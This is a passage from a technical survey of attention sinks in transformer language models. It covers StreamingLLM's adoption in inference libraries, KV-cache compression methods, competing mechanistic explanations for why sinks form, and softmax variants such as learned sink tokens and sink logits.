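With that addition, the cache grows with the text again, because the model needs the keys of all the middle tokens to find the five with the highest scores. Han and colleagues found that the middle tokens were unnecessary for good perplexity and fluent text, and useful only for tasks that depend on information far back in the input.

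## Kept sink tokens in inference software and later streaming systems

Keeping a few extra tokens in the cache takes no retraining, so software libraries can offer it for existing models. MIT HAN Lab lists four adoptions within about four months of the StreamingLLM paper. Intel added the method to its Extension for Transformers in October 2023, letting users run models continuously on ordinary processors with three lines of code. In December, Hugging Face added it to Transformers, its open library for running language models. Days later, researchers from Carnegie Mellon, the University of Washington and the company OctoAI demonstrated endless generation on an iPhone. In January 2024, NVIDIA added the method to TensorRT-LLM, its software for serving models on its own processors.

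Xiao, who devised the method, compiled this list and is the only source for the Intel and iPhone entries. Hugging Face's and NVIDIA's documentation confirms the other two, but suggests that neither company gives the method much prominence today.

### Hugging Face: from the library to an add-on

Hugging Face's version was a cache type called `SinkCache`. Its two main settings were `window_length`, the size of the cache, and `num_sink_tokens`, the number of first tokens to keep. Hugging Face warned in the source code that the model would no longer be able to generate anything that depended on discarded text.

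Hugging Face's *Cache strategies*, the 2026 guide for version 5.8.1 of the library, does not include `SinkCache`. It describes a dynamic cache that grows with the text, a static cache with a fixed maximum size, and a quantized cache that stores keys and values at lower precision. The sink cache is now a separate add-on, Hugging Face's *sink_cache*. It has its own copy of the text-generation routine and a single contributor.

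Engineers have to load the add-on by name when calling the library's `generate` function. Add-ons can also fall behind the library. Hugging Face's *SepCache*, another cache method distributed this way, comes with instructions to install version 4.53 of Transformers and nothing newer, but the library has since passed version 5.

In any implementation, the size of the window matters more than the number of sink tokens. A write-up hosted by Hugging Face describes a test of an independent implementation in which a window of 1,024 tokens gave slightly worse perplexity at about 8,000 tokens than the ordinary growing cache. The write-up recommends raising the window to 8,192, which would close the gap and keep memory constant at about 14.85 GB.

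### NVIDIA: supported, then hard to find

NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list StreamingLLM support for Llama models under version 0.8.0 of TensorRT-LLM, and a `streaming_llm` option in the simpler Python interface under 0.9.0. The notes give no dates for these versions, but 0.9.0 requires NVIDIA's software containers from February 2024, which fits with Xiao dating the first support to January.

NVIDIA's *Multi-Head, Multi-Query, and Group-Query Attention*, a page from the older documentation, explains the settings. The engineer turns on the `streamingllm` flag, then sets `max_attention_window_size` to the number of tokens the cache may hold and `sink_token_length` to the number of first tokens to keep, which count towards the window. The software numbers positions within the cache, as the original method does. With the flag off, the same window setting produces plain window attention, using a circular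 buffer in which new tokens overwrite the oldest, including the first.

The software computes attention over the whole prompt and trims the cache to the window only afterwards, so memory and time per token are constant only during generation. A very long prompt still requires full attention, and one longer than the model's trained length should fail in the same way as a full cache.

Version 1.0 made a new PyTorch-based system the default and removed documentation for the older TensorRT workflow. The release notes up to version 1.2 do not announce the removal of StreamingLLM. But NVIDIA's newer guide, *Long Sequences*, describes only a sliding window that stores the last $N$ tokens, set with `max_attention_window`, with no setting for sink tokens. NVIDIA may never have rebuilt the feature for the new system. An engineer who set a short window in the new system for an old Llama model would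 get the method that collapses, and the guide does not warn about this.

Using a window without sink tokens is less risky than it was in 2023, because some newer models are trained with windowed attention. Hugging Face's cache guide names Mistral and Gemma 2 as models whose caches stop growing once the windowed layers are full. In these layers, tokens far enough into the text could not attend to the first token during training, so the model learned to work without it. NVIDIA's setting accepts a different window for each layer, which suits models that mix short windows with full attention.

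### Why cache compression spares the first tokens

StreamingLLM discards every token between the first ones and the recent ones, while researchers on cache compression try to keep the useful ones. *KV Cache Compression and Its Infra Problems* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard recipe that took shape in 2023: always keep the sinks and a window of recent tokens, and use the remaining space for "heavy hitters", the roughly 20% of tokens that collect 80% of the attention. Su and colleagues call keeping the sinks "sink token preservation" and find it in many studies of cache compression and of sparse attention, in which the model compares each query with only some of the keys.

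Methods that rank tokens by attention would mostly keep the sinks without a special rule. An early example, H2O, adds up the attention each cached token has received and evicts the token with the lowest total at every step. Suppose the cache holds 2,048 tokens and the first one receives half of the attention. After 100 steps its total is 50, while the other tokens average about 0.02. A rule that protects sinks matters more for methods that evict tokens by other criteria, such as age.

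SnapKV, which Mao and colleagues consider the most influential refinement of H2O, scores tokens only once, after the model has read the prompt. It measures how much the last few tokens, called the observation window, attend to each earlier token, then keeps the highest-scoring tokens within the budget and permanently evicts the rest. The observation window has to be small because, with RoPE, a query's direction depends on its position, and Mao and colleagues report that only about the latest 25 queries reflect where the model is currently attending. A fact that draws no attention at that moment is lost, even if a later reasoning step depends on it.

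Mao and colleagues compared SnapKV with two other compression methods on competition mathematics. Each method had a budget of 512 tokens on the MATH 500 problems and 2,048 tokens on the AIME contests, the latter a sixteenth of a full 32,000-token solution.

| Problems solved | Full cache | TriAttention | SnapKV | R-KV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 57.1% | 42.1% | 34.6% | 25.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 40.8% | 32.9% | 20.0% | 17.5% |
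| MATH 500 | 69.6% | 56.0% | 49.2% | 46.4% |

SnapKV still solves many problems with a small fraction of the cache, but on AIME 2025 it loses half of the correct answers. The comparison has no run without the exemption, so it can't show how much of the remaining accuracy depends on the sinks. The closest measurement is still Xiao and colleagues' test of how many first tokens to keep, in which Llama-2-7B collapsed when none were kept. That test also kept no heavy hitters, and some of those might have served as substitute sinks.

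The table also comes from TriAttention's developers, and their method did best of the three. It scores tokens by the geometry of the model's learned queries and keys before RoPE rotates them, and does not use attention weights. With a slightly larger budget of 3,072 tokens, it matched the full cache's 40.8% on AIME 2025, generated text 2.5 times as fast and cut cache memory by a factor of 10.7.

### An advantage of the fixed rule

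Most of these methods work better in research experiments than in serving software. One reason Mao and colleagues give is that production systems compute attention with FlashAttention, a fast routine that never writes the full table of attention scores to the GPU's main memory. Methods that rank tokens by attention need those scores, and H2O's reference implementation gives up FlashAttention to get them. Among the methods of this period that Mao and colleagues discuss, only StreamingLLM's fixed rule works without the scores.

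The second reason is how servers such as vLLM store the cache. They divide memory into blocks of about 16 tokens and can free a block only when it is empty. In Mao and colleagues' example, a method evicts 14,400 of 16,000 tokens, and the remaining 1,600 are scattered over about 1,000 blocks. Almost every block still holds at least one token, so the server recovers almost no memory.

The fixed rule largely avoids this too. If the same 1,600 places hold the first four tokens and the latest 1,596, the kept tokens occupy the first block and the last 100, which frees the other 899. The only permanent waste is the 12 empty places beside the sink tokens. TriAttention gets a similar result by moving the kept tokens together about every 128 generated tokens, but this requires more changes to the server.

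Kept prefixes are also used in quantization. Storing a model's activations at low precision works badly when a few are enormous, because the scale has to stretch to cover them. MIT HAN Lab describes CushionCache, a method by Son and colleagues that puts a sink prefix designed to reduce these outliers in front of the text.

### Streaming video

Video generators that produce frames in successive chunks have the same memory problem on a larger scale. Their tokens are image patches, and they cache keys and values for every frame so far. Mao and colleagues report that within seconds of video at 480p, a modest resolution, the cache becomes larger than the model's parameters.

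Applying StreamingLLM's rule to video would mean keeping the first frames in the cache permanently. Those frames show what the subject and setting look like, so keeping them could help the video stay consistent over time. They would therefore not be sinks under the two-part definition, and blank frames would not be expected to have the same effect.

The video systems that Mao and colleagues describe save memory in other ways. LongLive is a real-time generator built on a video model with 1.3 billion parameters. Mao and colleagues report that using TriAttention's scores to choose which frames to evict halves LongLive's cache with a negligible drop in quality, but they do not measure what the first frames contribute. LongLive 2.0, with 5 billion parameters, keeps a sliding window of cached frames and stores both the cache and the model's parameters in 4 bits per number. This saves about 10 GB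 of cache memory and raises throughput by a factor of 1.84. Neighbouring frames are similar, so Quant VideoGen can go down to 2 bits by grouping near-identical tokens and storing only each token's small difference from the group average. This compresses the cache up to sevenfold and adds less than 4% to the generation time.

### How much the method is still needed

In 2023, an ordinary long chat could run past Llama-2's trained length. Context windows now hold up to a million tokens, and few conversations reach the limit. Many chat and agent products also have the model summarise older turns before the window fills. Summarising preserves some of the old content, which a sliding window discards. It also avoids the sink problem, because the software starts a fresh text with the summary near the top, and the new first token becomes the sink. The drawback is a pause while the model writes the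 summary and reads it back in.

Memory can run out long before a million tokens, particularly on small machines. Mao and colleagues calculate that Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, runs out of memory on a 24 GB processor after roughly 24,000 generated tokens, even with its parameters compressed to 4 bits. Reasoning models routinely write 32,000 tokens on hard problems. Keeping only the sink tokens and the most recent tokens would prevent the crash, but the model would lose the early steps of its solution. An agent that reads several documents and then writes a report on them has the same problem. Compression that also keeps part of the middle is better for these tasks. NVIDIA's *Sparse Attention in TensorRT LLM* describes newer methods of this kind, including RocketKV, which combines cache eviction with a changing selection of the most relevant tokens.

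The plain method still suits streams in which old text soon stops mattering, such as live captions or casual conversation on a phone. It is also useful for older models trained on short sequences, and for systems that need a strict memory limit with few changes to the serving software.

There is little evidence that companies use the method in production. Engineers can use it through libraries, and the iPhone demonstration shows that it works on small hardware, but MIT HAN Lab, Hugging Face and NVIDIA name no product that relies on it. Hugging Face's move to an add-on suggests modest demand, though libraries also move features out to reduce maintenance. MIT HAN Lab counts OpenAI's open models as production use, but those models use a different technique, with a trained number in the softmax and no extra tokens kept in the cache.

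## What attention sinks do inside a model

An engineer can keep sink tokens in a cache without knowing why models form them, but anyone who wants to train a model without sinks needs to know, because removing something useful would make the model worse. Researchers have proposed four main explanations: sinks may let an attention head add nothing, act as a kind of bias that softmax forces on the model, stop tokens from blending into one another, or carry a shared signal to every token.

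### The no-op account

Softmax doesn't let a head attend to nothing, but a head can get almost the same result by putting nearly all of its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. On this account, that token is the sink, and the head attends to it whenever the head has nothing to add.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes one such head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. The head attends sharply to an apostrophe if the previous token is one, and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text. In the paper's example sentence, the apostrophe had the longest value vector and the start marker the shortest.

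Fesser and colleagues ran the cleanest test, on a small model trained for the purpose. It had one attention head and took 32 random vectors at a time as input. For some tokens the correct output was the unchanged input, so the head had to add nothing. For the others the head had to cancel the input. The model also had a spare token at the start, which it did not have to use. After training, the tokens that needed no update gave the spare token 99.3% of their attention, and the others gave it 1.2%. The spare token's value vector was about 125 times shorter than an ordinary one.

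They then changed one thing at a time in the trained model:

| Change | Error on the task |
|---|---|
| None | 0.019 |
| Set the sink's value to zero | 0.019 |
| Give the sink an ordinary token's value | 0.500 |
| Remove the sink and share its attention among the other tokens | 0.144 |

The second row shows that the sink's content does not matter, and the last two show that its emptiness does.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Yuval Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax models need a sink to solve a task in which they must act when a trigger token appears and do nothing otherwise. In any softmax model that solves it, at least one non-trigger token puts nearly all its attention on the start marker in at least one layer. Attention based on ReLU, which turns negative scores into zeros, can solve the same task without a sink.

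That proof covers one task, but Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) prove a more general equivalence in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*. Under mild conditions, which they checked in trained language models, a head outputs zero for a token exactly when that token attends to a sink. Some heads have each token attend to itself, which also stops information from moving between tokens. But a token's own value is usually not zero, so such a head still changes the token, much as a feed-forward block would. To help explain why heads use sinks instead, Súkeník and colleagues also show that, in a wide range of settings, a sink needs smaller parameters than having each token attend to itself, and training usually penalizes large parameters.

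The account's weak point is the phrase "close to zero". *Contribution Weights* (2026) examined an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found that the first token's value vectors are small but point away from those of ordinary tokens. Setting them to exactly zero turned the heads' outputs back towards the directions of ordinary values. The paper concludes that sinks actively suppress information.

A little arithmetic shows how that can happen. Suppose a head gives the sink 90% of its attention, and the values of the remaining tokens average out to a vector $v$. If the sink's value is zero, the output is $0.1v$, which is small but still there. If the sink's value is $-v/9$, the output is

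$$0.9 \times \left(-\tfrac{1}{9}v\right) + 0.1\,v = 0,$$

so a small value pointing the other way makes a better off switch than a value of zero. Fesser and colleagues' own bound allows for this. They prove that when a sink draws at least $1-\epsilon$ of a token's attention and the head's output is no longer than $\delta$, the sink's value $v_s$ satisfies

$$\lVert v_s \rVert \leq \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1-\epsilon},$$

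where $V$ is the length of the longest value. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$ the limit is $V/9$. The finding about Llama therefore refines the no-op account more than it refutes it, at least for heads where the two contributions nearly cancel.

### The key-bias account

To study how training affects sinks, Gu and colleagues trained Llama-style models of about 60 million parameters on 5 billion tokens, varying one condition at a time. In the standard setup, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000 and ended up in 18% of heads. Lower learning rates delayed and weakened them, and with too little training data they disappeared. Weight decay, which penalizes large parameters, raised the proportion to 41% at five times its standard strength, but fifty times the standard strength ruined the model and left no sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their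 7-billion-parameter models, where cutting the learning rate to a quarter reduced the proportion of heads with sinks from 46% to 19% and raised perplexity from 10.1 to 11.8. Sinks in ordinary transformers are thus partly a sign that training went well.

Where the sink forms depends on the data and the loss. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first token of every training text with a random one, the sink stayed there and grew stronger, appearing in 27% of heads. When they randomized the first two tokens, it moved to the second. When they always put the same token in second or third place, that token became the sink. When they trained a model that did not have to predict its first five tokens, the sink spread over those five. Position encoding made little difference, since all six variants they tried developed sinks, including one with no position encoding.

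Their main conclusion is that the first token serves as a key bias, meaning a fixed key that takes up attention without contributing a value. In Llama-3-8B its key is actually shorter than other keys, but it points in nearly the same direction as most queries, so its score is high anyway. To test the idea they gave each head a trainable extra key $k^*$ with a value fixed at zero, which changes the weights to

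$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{q_i \cdot k^*/\sqrt{d_k}} + \sum_{l=1}^{i} e^{s_{il}}}.$$

Adding an extra key lets the weights on real tokens add up to less than 1. The sink left the first token entirely and moved to the extra key, where 73% of heads had a sink. Adding a trainable value without a key left the first-token sink almost unchanged. Sink logits, the subject of the next section, replace the product of the query and the extra key in the denominator with one trained number.

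They then gave the extra key a fixed value vector that was not zero and made it longer:

| Length of the extra key's value | 0 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads with a sink on the extra key | 73.3% | 70.0% | 44.4% | 1.5% |
| Heads with a sink on the first token | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.7% | 25.9% |
| Validation loss | 3.72 | 3.72 | 3.72 | 3.71 |

(Validation loss is the average negative log-probability of the next token in text held back from training.) As the extra key began to add something to the output, the heads' attention shifted back to the first token, whose value the model could still learn to keep small. This is the best evidence that heads in language models attend to sinks because sinks add little to the output.

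If softmax's fixed total is the cause, attention without it should have no sinks. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 on its own:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s_{ij}}}.$$

With sigmoid in place of softmax, a head can give every token a weight near zero. Sigmoid weights don't add up to 1, so they were rescaled afterwards to measure the first token's share. Only 0.4% of heads had a sink, down from 18% with softmax, and the loss improved slightly, from 3.73 to 3.70. When the sigmoid weights were divided by their sum during training, so that they added up to 1 again, sinks returned in 30% of heads. Sinks therefore depend on the fixed total, not on the exponential in softmax. At 1 billion parameters, the proportion of heads with a sink fell from 45% with softmax to 2.5% with sigmoid.

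The sigmoid model had one billion parameters, which is small for a language model, and its loss was slightly worse, 3.10 against 3.07, or about 3% higher perplexity. More importantly, the account explains why a head that needs to give real tokens less than its full attention ends up with a sink, but not why so many heads need to do that. The no-op account gives one reason, and Barbero and colleagues propose another.

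### The over-mixing account

Attention averages information across tokens, and a deep model does this dozens of times. In simplified transformers without residual connections, repeated averaging makes all the tokens' vectors converge until they are indistinguishable. Long texts cause a related problem, in which the vectors of the last tokens become nearly identical. Barbero and colleagues call both problems over-mixing and argue that sinks slow it down.

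They measure mixing by how much a small change in one token's starting vector $x_i^{(0)}$ alters another token's vector after $L$ layers, and they prove an upper limit:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \leq C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar a^{(1)}\, \bar a^{(2)} \cdots \bar a^{(L)}.$$

$C$ is the most that any layer can amplify a change. A path goes from token $i$ to token $j$, one step per layer. Each $\bar a$ is the sum of the heads' attention weights for that step, plus a term for staying on the same token through the residual stream. If every head gives 80% of its attention to the first token, the weights among the other tokens shrink to about a fifth of what they would be without the sink, and the contribution of a path that moves between ordinary tokens in two layers shrinks to about a twenty-fifth.

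The perturbation test changed a single word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and measured how far every later token's vector moved in every layer. The change stayed fairly contained when the prompt included the start marker, but it spread much more strongly when the marker was removed, and the attention maps became visibly smoother.

The account also predicts stronger sinks in larger models, which have more layers and heads to mix through. Barbero and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 on 170 prompts, counting a head as having a sink only if its first-token share was above 0.8 (Gu and colleagues used 0.3). Sinks appeared in 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion and 78% in the 405-billion. The researchers also trained models of about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths. Almost no sinks formed with 128-token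 texts, but they were much more common with longer texts.

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that attention changes with depth in the models they studied. It is spread widely in the early layers, up to roughly the first fifth of the network. Sinks then dominate until about 85% of the way through, and attention becomes local in the last layers. They interpret the early layers as a phase of mixing information between tokens, which the model then largely shuts off.

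This evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because removing the start marker from Gemma may put the model in a state that never occurred in training, as well as reducing its protection against mixing. In small models that Barbero and colleagues trained with the marker always in first place, 91% of heads had a sink. Removing the marker eliminated the sinks and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The wider spread of small changes in Gemma could likewise be one symptom of a model that no longer works properly without the marker.

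The amount of training also confounds the comparison of sizes, because larger models are usually trained on more tokens and training alone strengthens sinks. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues doubled the training of a fixed-size model from 100 to 200 billion tokens, the proportion of heads with sinks rose from 46% to 63%.

Their results on text length are harder to reconcile with the account. At 7 billion parameters, extra length made little difference, with sinks in 42% of heads for texts of up to 256 tokens and 46% for texts of up to 4,096. They then computed the training loss only on positions from 1,024 to 4,096, so the model was never trained to predict from a short context. Over-mixing should be worst there, but the proportion of heads with sinks fell to 13%, with perplexity unchanged at 10.1. Their explanation is that sinks help a head concentrate on nearby tokens, because attention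 it doesn't need for them can go to the first token instead of to distant text. Apart from the first token, the heads with sinks did attend mostly to nearby tokens.

Súkeník and colleagues show that more evenly spread attention doesn't necessarily blend tokens more, since the matrix that turns values into outputs can push them apart again and the residual stream helps preserve their differences. But in most heads of four trained models, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, tokens did become more alike as attention became more even, so over-mixing seems to be a real danger in practice. Tokens could avoid it equally well by attending to themselves instead of a sink, so Súkeník and colleagues also need their argument about parameter size to explain why models use sinks.

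### The broadcast account

All three accounts so far treat the sink's value as unimportant. On the broadcast account, a sink has a value of ordinary size, and many tokens attend to it so that the head can add that value to all of them. The attention map looks the same for a broadcast as for a no-op, and Fesser and colleagues propose two measurements to distinguish them. The value norm compares the length of the sink's value vector with the lengths of other tokens' value vectors. The output rank measures how many independent directions the head's outputs cover, and is about 1 if every token receives the same vector, differing only in strength. They compute it as the stable rank, the sum of the squared entries of the output matrix divided by the square of its largest singular value.

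In a made-up example, an attention head has a sink and three later tokens, X, Y and Z. Each later token puts 90% of its attention on the sink and 10% on itself. The value vectors of X, Y and Z are $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(-2,0)$, all of length 2.

| | As a no-op | As a broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| Sink's value | $(0, 0)$ | $(2, 0)$ |
| Added to X | $(0.2, 0)$ | $(2.0, 0)$ |
| Added to Y | $(0, 0.2)$ | $(1.8, 0.2)$ |
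| Added to Z | $(-0.2, 0)$ | $(1.6, 0)$ |
| Value norm, relative to other tokens | 0 | 1 |
| Stable rank of the outputs | 1.5 | about 1.0 |

The no-op head adds a tenth of what each token's own value would contribute at full weight. The broadcast head adds nearly the same sizeable vector to all three tokens. Setting the sink's value to zero leaves the no-op head unchanged and turns the broadcast head into a no-op. Deleting the sink and rescaling the remaining weights, as happens in window attention, makes both heads output the tokens' full values, which is a tenfold increase for the no-op head.

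Fesser and colleagues applied the measurements to DINOv2, a family of vision transformers from Meta, and found both kinds of sink in the same model. Sinks in the early and middle layers mostly looked like no-ops, and sinks in the deeper layers like broadcasts. Setting a sink's value to zero hardly changed the model's final representations for no-op sinks, but did change them for broadcast sinks. Replacing a no-op sink's value with the sink value from another image also made little difference, while replacing it with an ordinary token's value did considerable damage. Cutting off attention to the sink had a large effect for both kinds.

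Replacing a broadcast sink's value with one from a different image had much less effect than inserting an ordinary value. So in the heads tested, the sink mostly adds the same vector whatever the image shows. The sink did carry input-specific content in a small model that had to copy a chosen token's content to every position. Swapping in the sink's value from another input made that model output the other input's content. Trained vision models may need to broadcast input-specific content less often.

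No-op sinks and broadcast sinks respond differently to changes in architecture. Gated attention lets a head multiply its output by a learned factor near zero, so the head no longer needs a no-op sink. Adding gates to a vision transformer reduced no-op sinks from 0.25 to 0.00 per image but increased broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. Accuracy on a standard image-classification test rose from 60.2% to 61.0%. Counting all sinks together would wrongly suggest that gating made things worse, because the total rose even though gating removed the no-op sinks. Adding a separate pathway for shared information reduced broadcast sinks to 0.53 per image.

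The main doubt is how far this applies to language models. In a vision transformer, a sink token can gather information from the whole image before other tokens attend to it. The first token of a text can't do this, because the causal mask lets it attend only to itself. If every text starts with the same marker, that position can only broadcast a constant. Later sinks, such as the first full stop, could carry some information about the text before them.

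Some evidence suggests that sinks broadcast a constant signal in models that produce text. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) studied language models that take in several kinds of input, such as sound and images. The sinks' values were small, but they acted as a shared bias on the outputs of all tokens. Relaxing the causal mask so that sinks could take in more of the context improved results, and so did rotating each head's output slightly towards the sink's value. A low value norm alone therefore doesn't prove that a sink is a no-op, because small values can matter when every token receives them.

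### How massive activations produce sinks, and when they don't

The four accounts concern what sinks are for, while much of the research on massive activations examines how a model creates sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced the process in Llama and Qwen models.

In Llama-2-7B, the feed-forward block in the second layer adds the massive activations, and the one in the second-to-last layer cancels them. The second-layer block greatly amplifies any vector that points in one particular direction. The first token attends only to itself, so the earlier attention blocks apply the same transformation to it in every text, which turns almost any token towards that direction. Of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, 99.65% developed massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so they undergo a similar process.

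Normalization then turns the extreme values into a sink. Before each attention block, the model rescales every token's vector $h$ of $d$ numbers to a fixed length:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}.$$

In Llama-2-7B, $d$ is 4,096 and the fixed length is 64. If one number in a vector is 2,600 and the rest are around 0.2, rescaling turns the 2,600 into about 64 and the others into about 0.005. In an ordinary token, where every number is around 0.2, each becomes about 1. Rescaling therefore removes nearly everything that distinguishes one first token from another, so the first token's key is almost the same in every text. To attend to the first token, a head only has to learn queries that point towards this key.

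Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed that a trained model depends on this process by removing what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token of Llama-3-8B. The massive activations did not form, and the proportion of heads with sinks fell from 85–100% in each layer to zero.

Models trained under different conditions can have attention sinks without massive activations, or the reverse. Extra normalization, described in the first section, kept sinks while sharply reducing the largest activation. When only the queries and keys were normalized, the largest activation was just 92, yet 42% of heads had sinks. The model trained only on positions from 1,024 to 4,096 had sinks in just 13% of heads but activations as large as 38,470. These results don't conflict with those from deleting parts of trained models, because deletion shows what a trained model relies on, while training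 without a part shows whether a model can learn to produce the same effect another way.

Head size had a strong effect on sinks. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues shortened each head's key and query vectors from 128 numbers to 8, the proportion of heads with sinks fell from 46% to 4%, though perplexity rose from 10.1 to 11.3. Their explanation is that a head with only a few dimensions has little room to keep the sink's key apart from the others.

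### GPT-2 makes its sink another way

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, worked out the full mechanism for one small model, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from 2019. GPT-2 adds a trained bias vector $b$ to every query, which the Llama models do not. Written out, the score before scaling is

$$(W_q x_i + b) \cdot k_j = W_q x_i \cdot k_j + b \cdot k_j,$$

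where $W_q x_i$ is the query without its bias. The term $b \cdot k_j$ does not depend on the token that is attending, so a key that lines up with $b$ gets a higher score from every token. GPT-2 also adds a trained vector for each absolute position. The first layer's feed-forward block turns the vector for position 1 into one with extreme values in three of its numbers, and the key matrices translate those three into a key that lines up with $b$.

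To check each part, the researchers changed the model while it processed 300 texts of 40 tokens and measured the average attention to the first token in layers 4 to 11:

| Change | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| Set the query bias to zero | 25% |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 2% |
| Erase the first token's own embedding | 56% |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 28% |
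| Make the key matrices ignore the three extreme numbers | 37% |
| Make them ignore three random numbers | 56% |

The position vector is the main cause of the sink, and which word comes first has no effect. Part of the sink remained in several tests, so the sink in GPT-2 must have other, smaller causes that Ran-Milo and colleagues did not identify.

None of these parts is essential to sinks in all transformers. Llama models have sinks but no query bias. Gu and colleagues found sinks in a model without position encodings, and other researchers have found them in transformers without feed-forward blocks. Sinks therefore seem to form from whatever parts an architecture has. Deleting one component from a trained model may remove the sink in that model but have no effect on the sink in another. If developers leave the component out before training, the model may develop a sink in another way.

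*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (September 2026) looked for something these routes have in common by testing five models on texts made of a single repeated token. No head in any model had a first-token sink, and Gu and colleagues had seen the same in Llama and Mistral models. With one different token among the copies, 68% to 80% of heads in Llama-2-7B had a first-token sink, as did 42% to 55% in Qwen2-7B. The study's hypothesis is that a token becomes a sink when its value has not mixed with different values. Only the first token is guaranteed to meet this condition in ordinary text, but every token meets it in a repeated text, so the attention spreads out. The effect was weaker in Mistral-7B, and a small Pythia model had almost no first-token sinks in any test, though its attention shifted in the predicted direction.

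### Which explanations fit together

The no-op and key-bias accounts are compatible, since the first describes what a head gains from a sink and the second describes the constraint that makes the sink necessary. Both predict that sinks should disappear when a head can give every token a weight near zero, as they did with sigmoid attention.

The over-mixing explanation is compatible with both, because a head that adds nothing also mixes nothing. Barbero and colleagues describe the sink as an approximate no-op. The explanations differ on why training produces sinks. A head could learn to stay idle because idling helps its own predictions, and less mixing across the model would then be a side effect. The model trained only on later positions reached the same perplexity with far fewer sinks, which counts against the stronger claim that deep models need sinks to handle long texts.

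A single sink can't be both a pure no-op and a strong broadcast, since its value can't be both negligible and large. But one model can contain both kinds, as DINOv2 does. A broadcasting sink can still protect against over-mixing, since adding the same vector to every token preserves the differences between tokens. Gu and colleagues' experiment with longer value vectors suggests that the small language models they trained mostly used the no-op kind. But they imposed arbitrary vectors, so a model that learned its own vector might still broadcast a useful constant.

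## Learned sink tokens, sink logits and other changes to the softmax

If attention heads mostly use the first token to absorb surplus attention, a developer can give the model a better sink before training starts. The least invasive way is to add one more term to the softmax denominator, alongside those of the real tokens. Researchers have tried several versions since 2023, which differ in how the model sets the term's score and whether the term also adds something to the head's output. A larger change is to replace softmax with a function that can give a token zero weight.

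### Four ways to add a sink

A learned sink token is an extra token that stands for no text. Xiao and colleagues put one at the start of every training text and let the model learn its starting vector along with its other parameters. Each layer then treats it like any other token and computes a key $k_0$ and a value $v_0$ for it. With $s_{ij}$ as the scores of the real tokens and $a_{i0}$ as the weight on the sink token, attention becomes

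$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{q_i \cdot k_0/\sqrt{d_k}} + \sum_{l=1}^{i} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = a_{i0}\,v_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{i} a_{ij}\,v_j.$$

The sink token comes first and attends only to itself, so its key and value are the same in every text.

Evan Miller proposed something simpler in a 2023 blog post, *Attention Is Off By One*, which was to add 1 to the denominator:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{1 + \sum_{l=1}^{i} e^{s_{il}}}.$$

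Researchers call a softmax with 1 added to its denominator softmax-off-by-one, softmax-1 or softmax+1. Since $e^0 = 1$, this equals ordinary attention with an extra token whose key and value are all zeros. Every query gives that key a score of 0, and the zero value adds nothing to the output. Xiao and colleagues therefore call it a zero sink. The added 1 lets a head abstain. MIT HAN Lab quotes Miller's description of ordinary softmax as a "deafening democracy where abstention is disallowed".

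Key-value biases come from Sun, Chen and colleagues' 2024 work on massive activations. They gave every head a trained key $k'$ and a trained value $v'$, which every token can attend to:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{q_i \cdot k'/\sqrt{d_k}} + \sum_{l=1}^{i} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = a_{i*}\,v' + \sum_{j=1}^{i} a_{ij}\,v_j,$$

where $a_{i*}$ is the weight on the extra key. The formula has the same form as the one for a learned sink token, but here the two vectors are parameters of the head itself. No extra token passes through the layers, and the training texts stay as they are. Fixing $v'$ at zero gives the key bias that Gu and colleagues used to draw the sink away from the first token.

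A sink logit replaces the whole product of query and key with one trained number $b$ per head:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{l=1}^{i} e^{s_{il}}}.$$

OpenAI used a learned sink logit for each attention head in gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its two open models released in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares this design to off-by-one attention and attention sinks, and explains that it lets a head attend to no token. The larger model has 36 layers with 64 heads each, so 2,304 of its 117 billion parameters are sink logits.

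The last column of this table gives the number of trained values each design would add to a model the size of Llama-2-7B.

| Design | Score of the extra sink | Value it adds | Trained numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned sink token | $q_i \cdot k_0/\sqrt{d_k}$ | $v_0$ | 4,096 |
| Zero sink | 0 | none | 0 |
| Key-value bias | $q_i \cdot k'/\sqrt{d_k}$ | $v'$ | 262,144 |
| Sink logit | $b$ | none | 1,024 |

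Sink logits are easy to confuse with learned sink tokens. Hugging Face's *GptOss*, the documentation page for running OpenAI's two models in its library, describes sink logits as auxiliary tokens appended to each head. Unlike a learned sink token, however, a sink logit has no position in the text and no key or value, so it takes up no room in the key-value cache.

### The 160-million-parameter experiment

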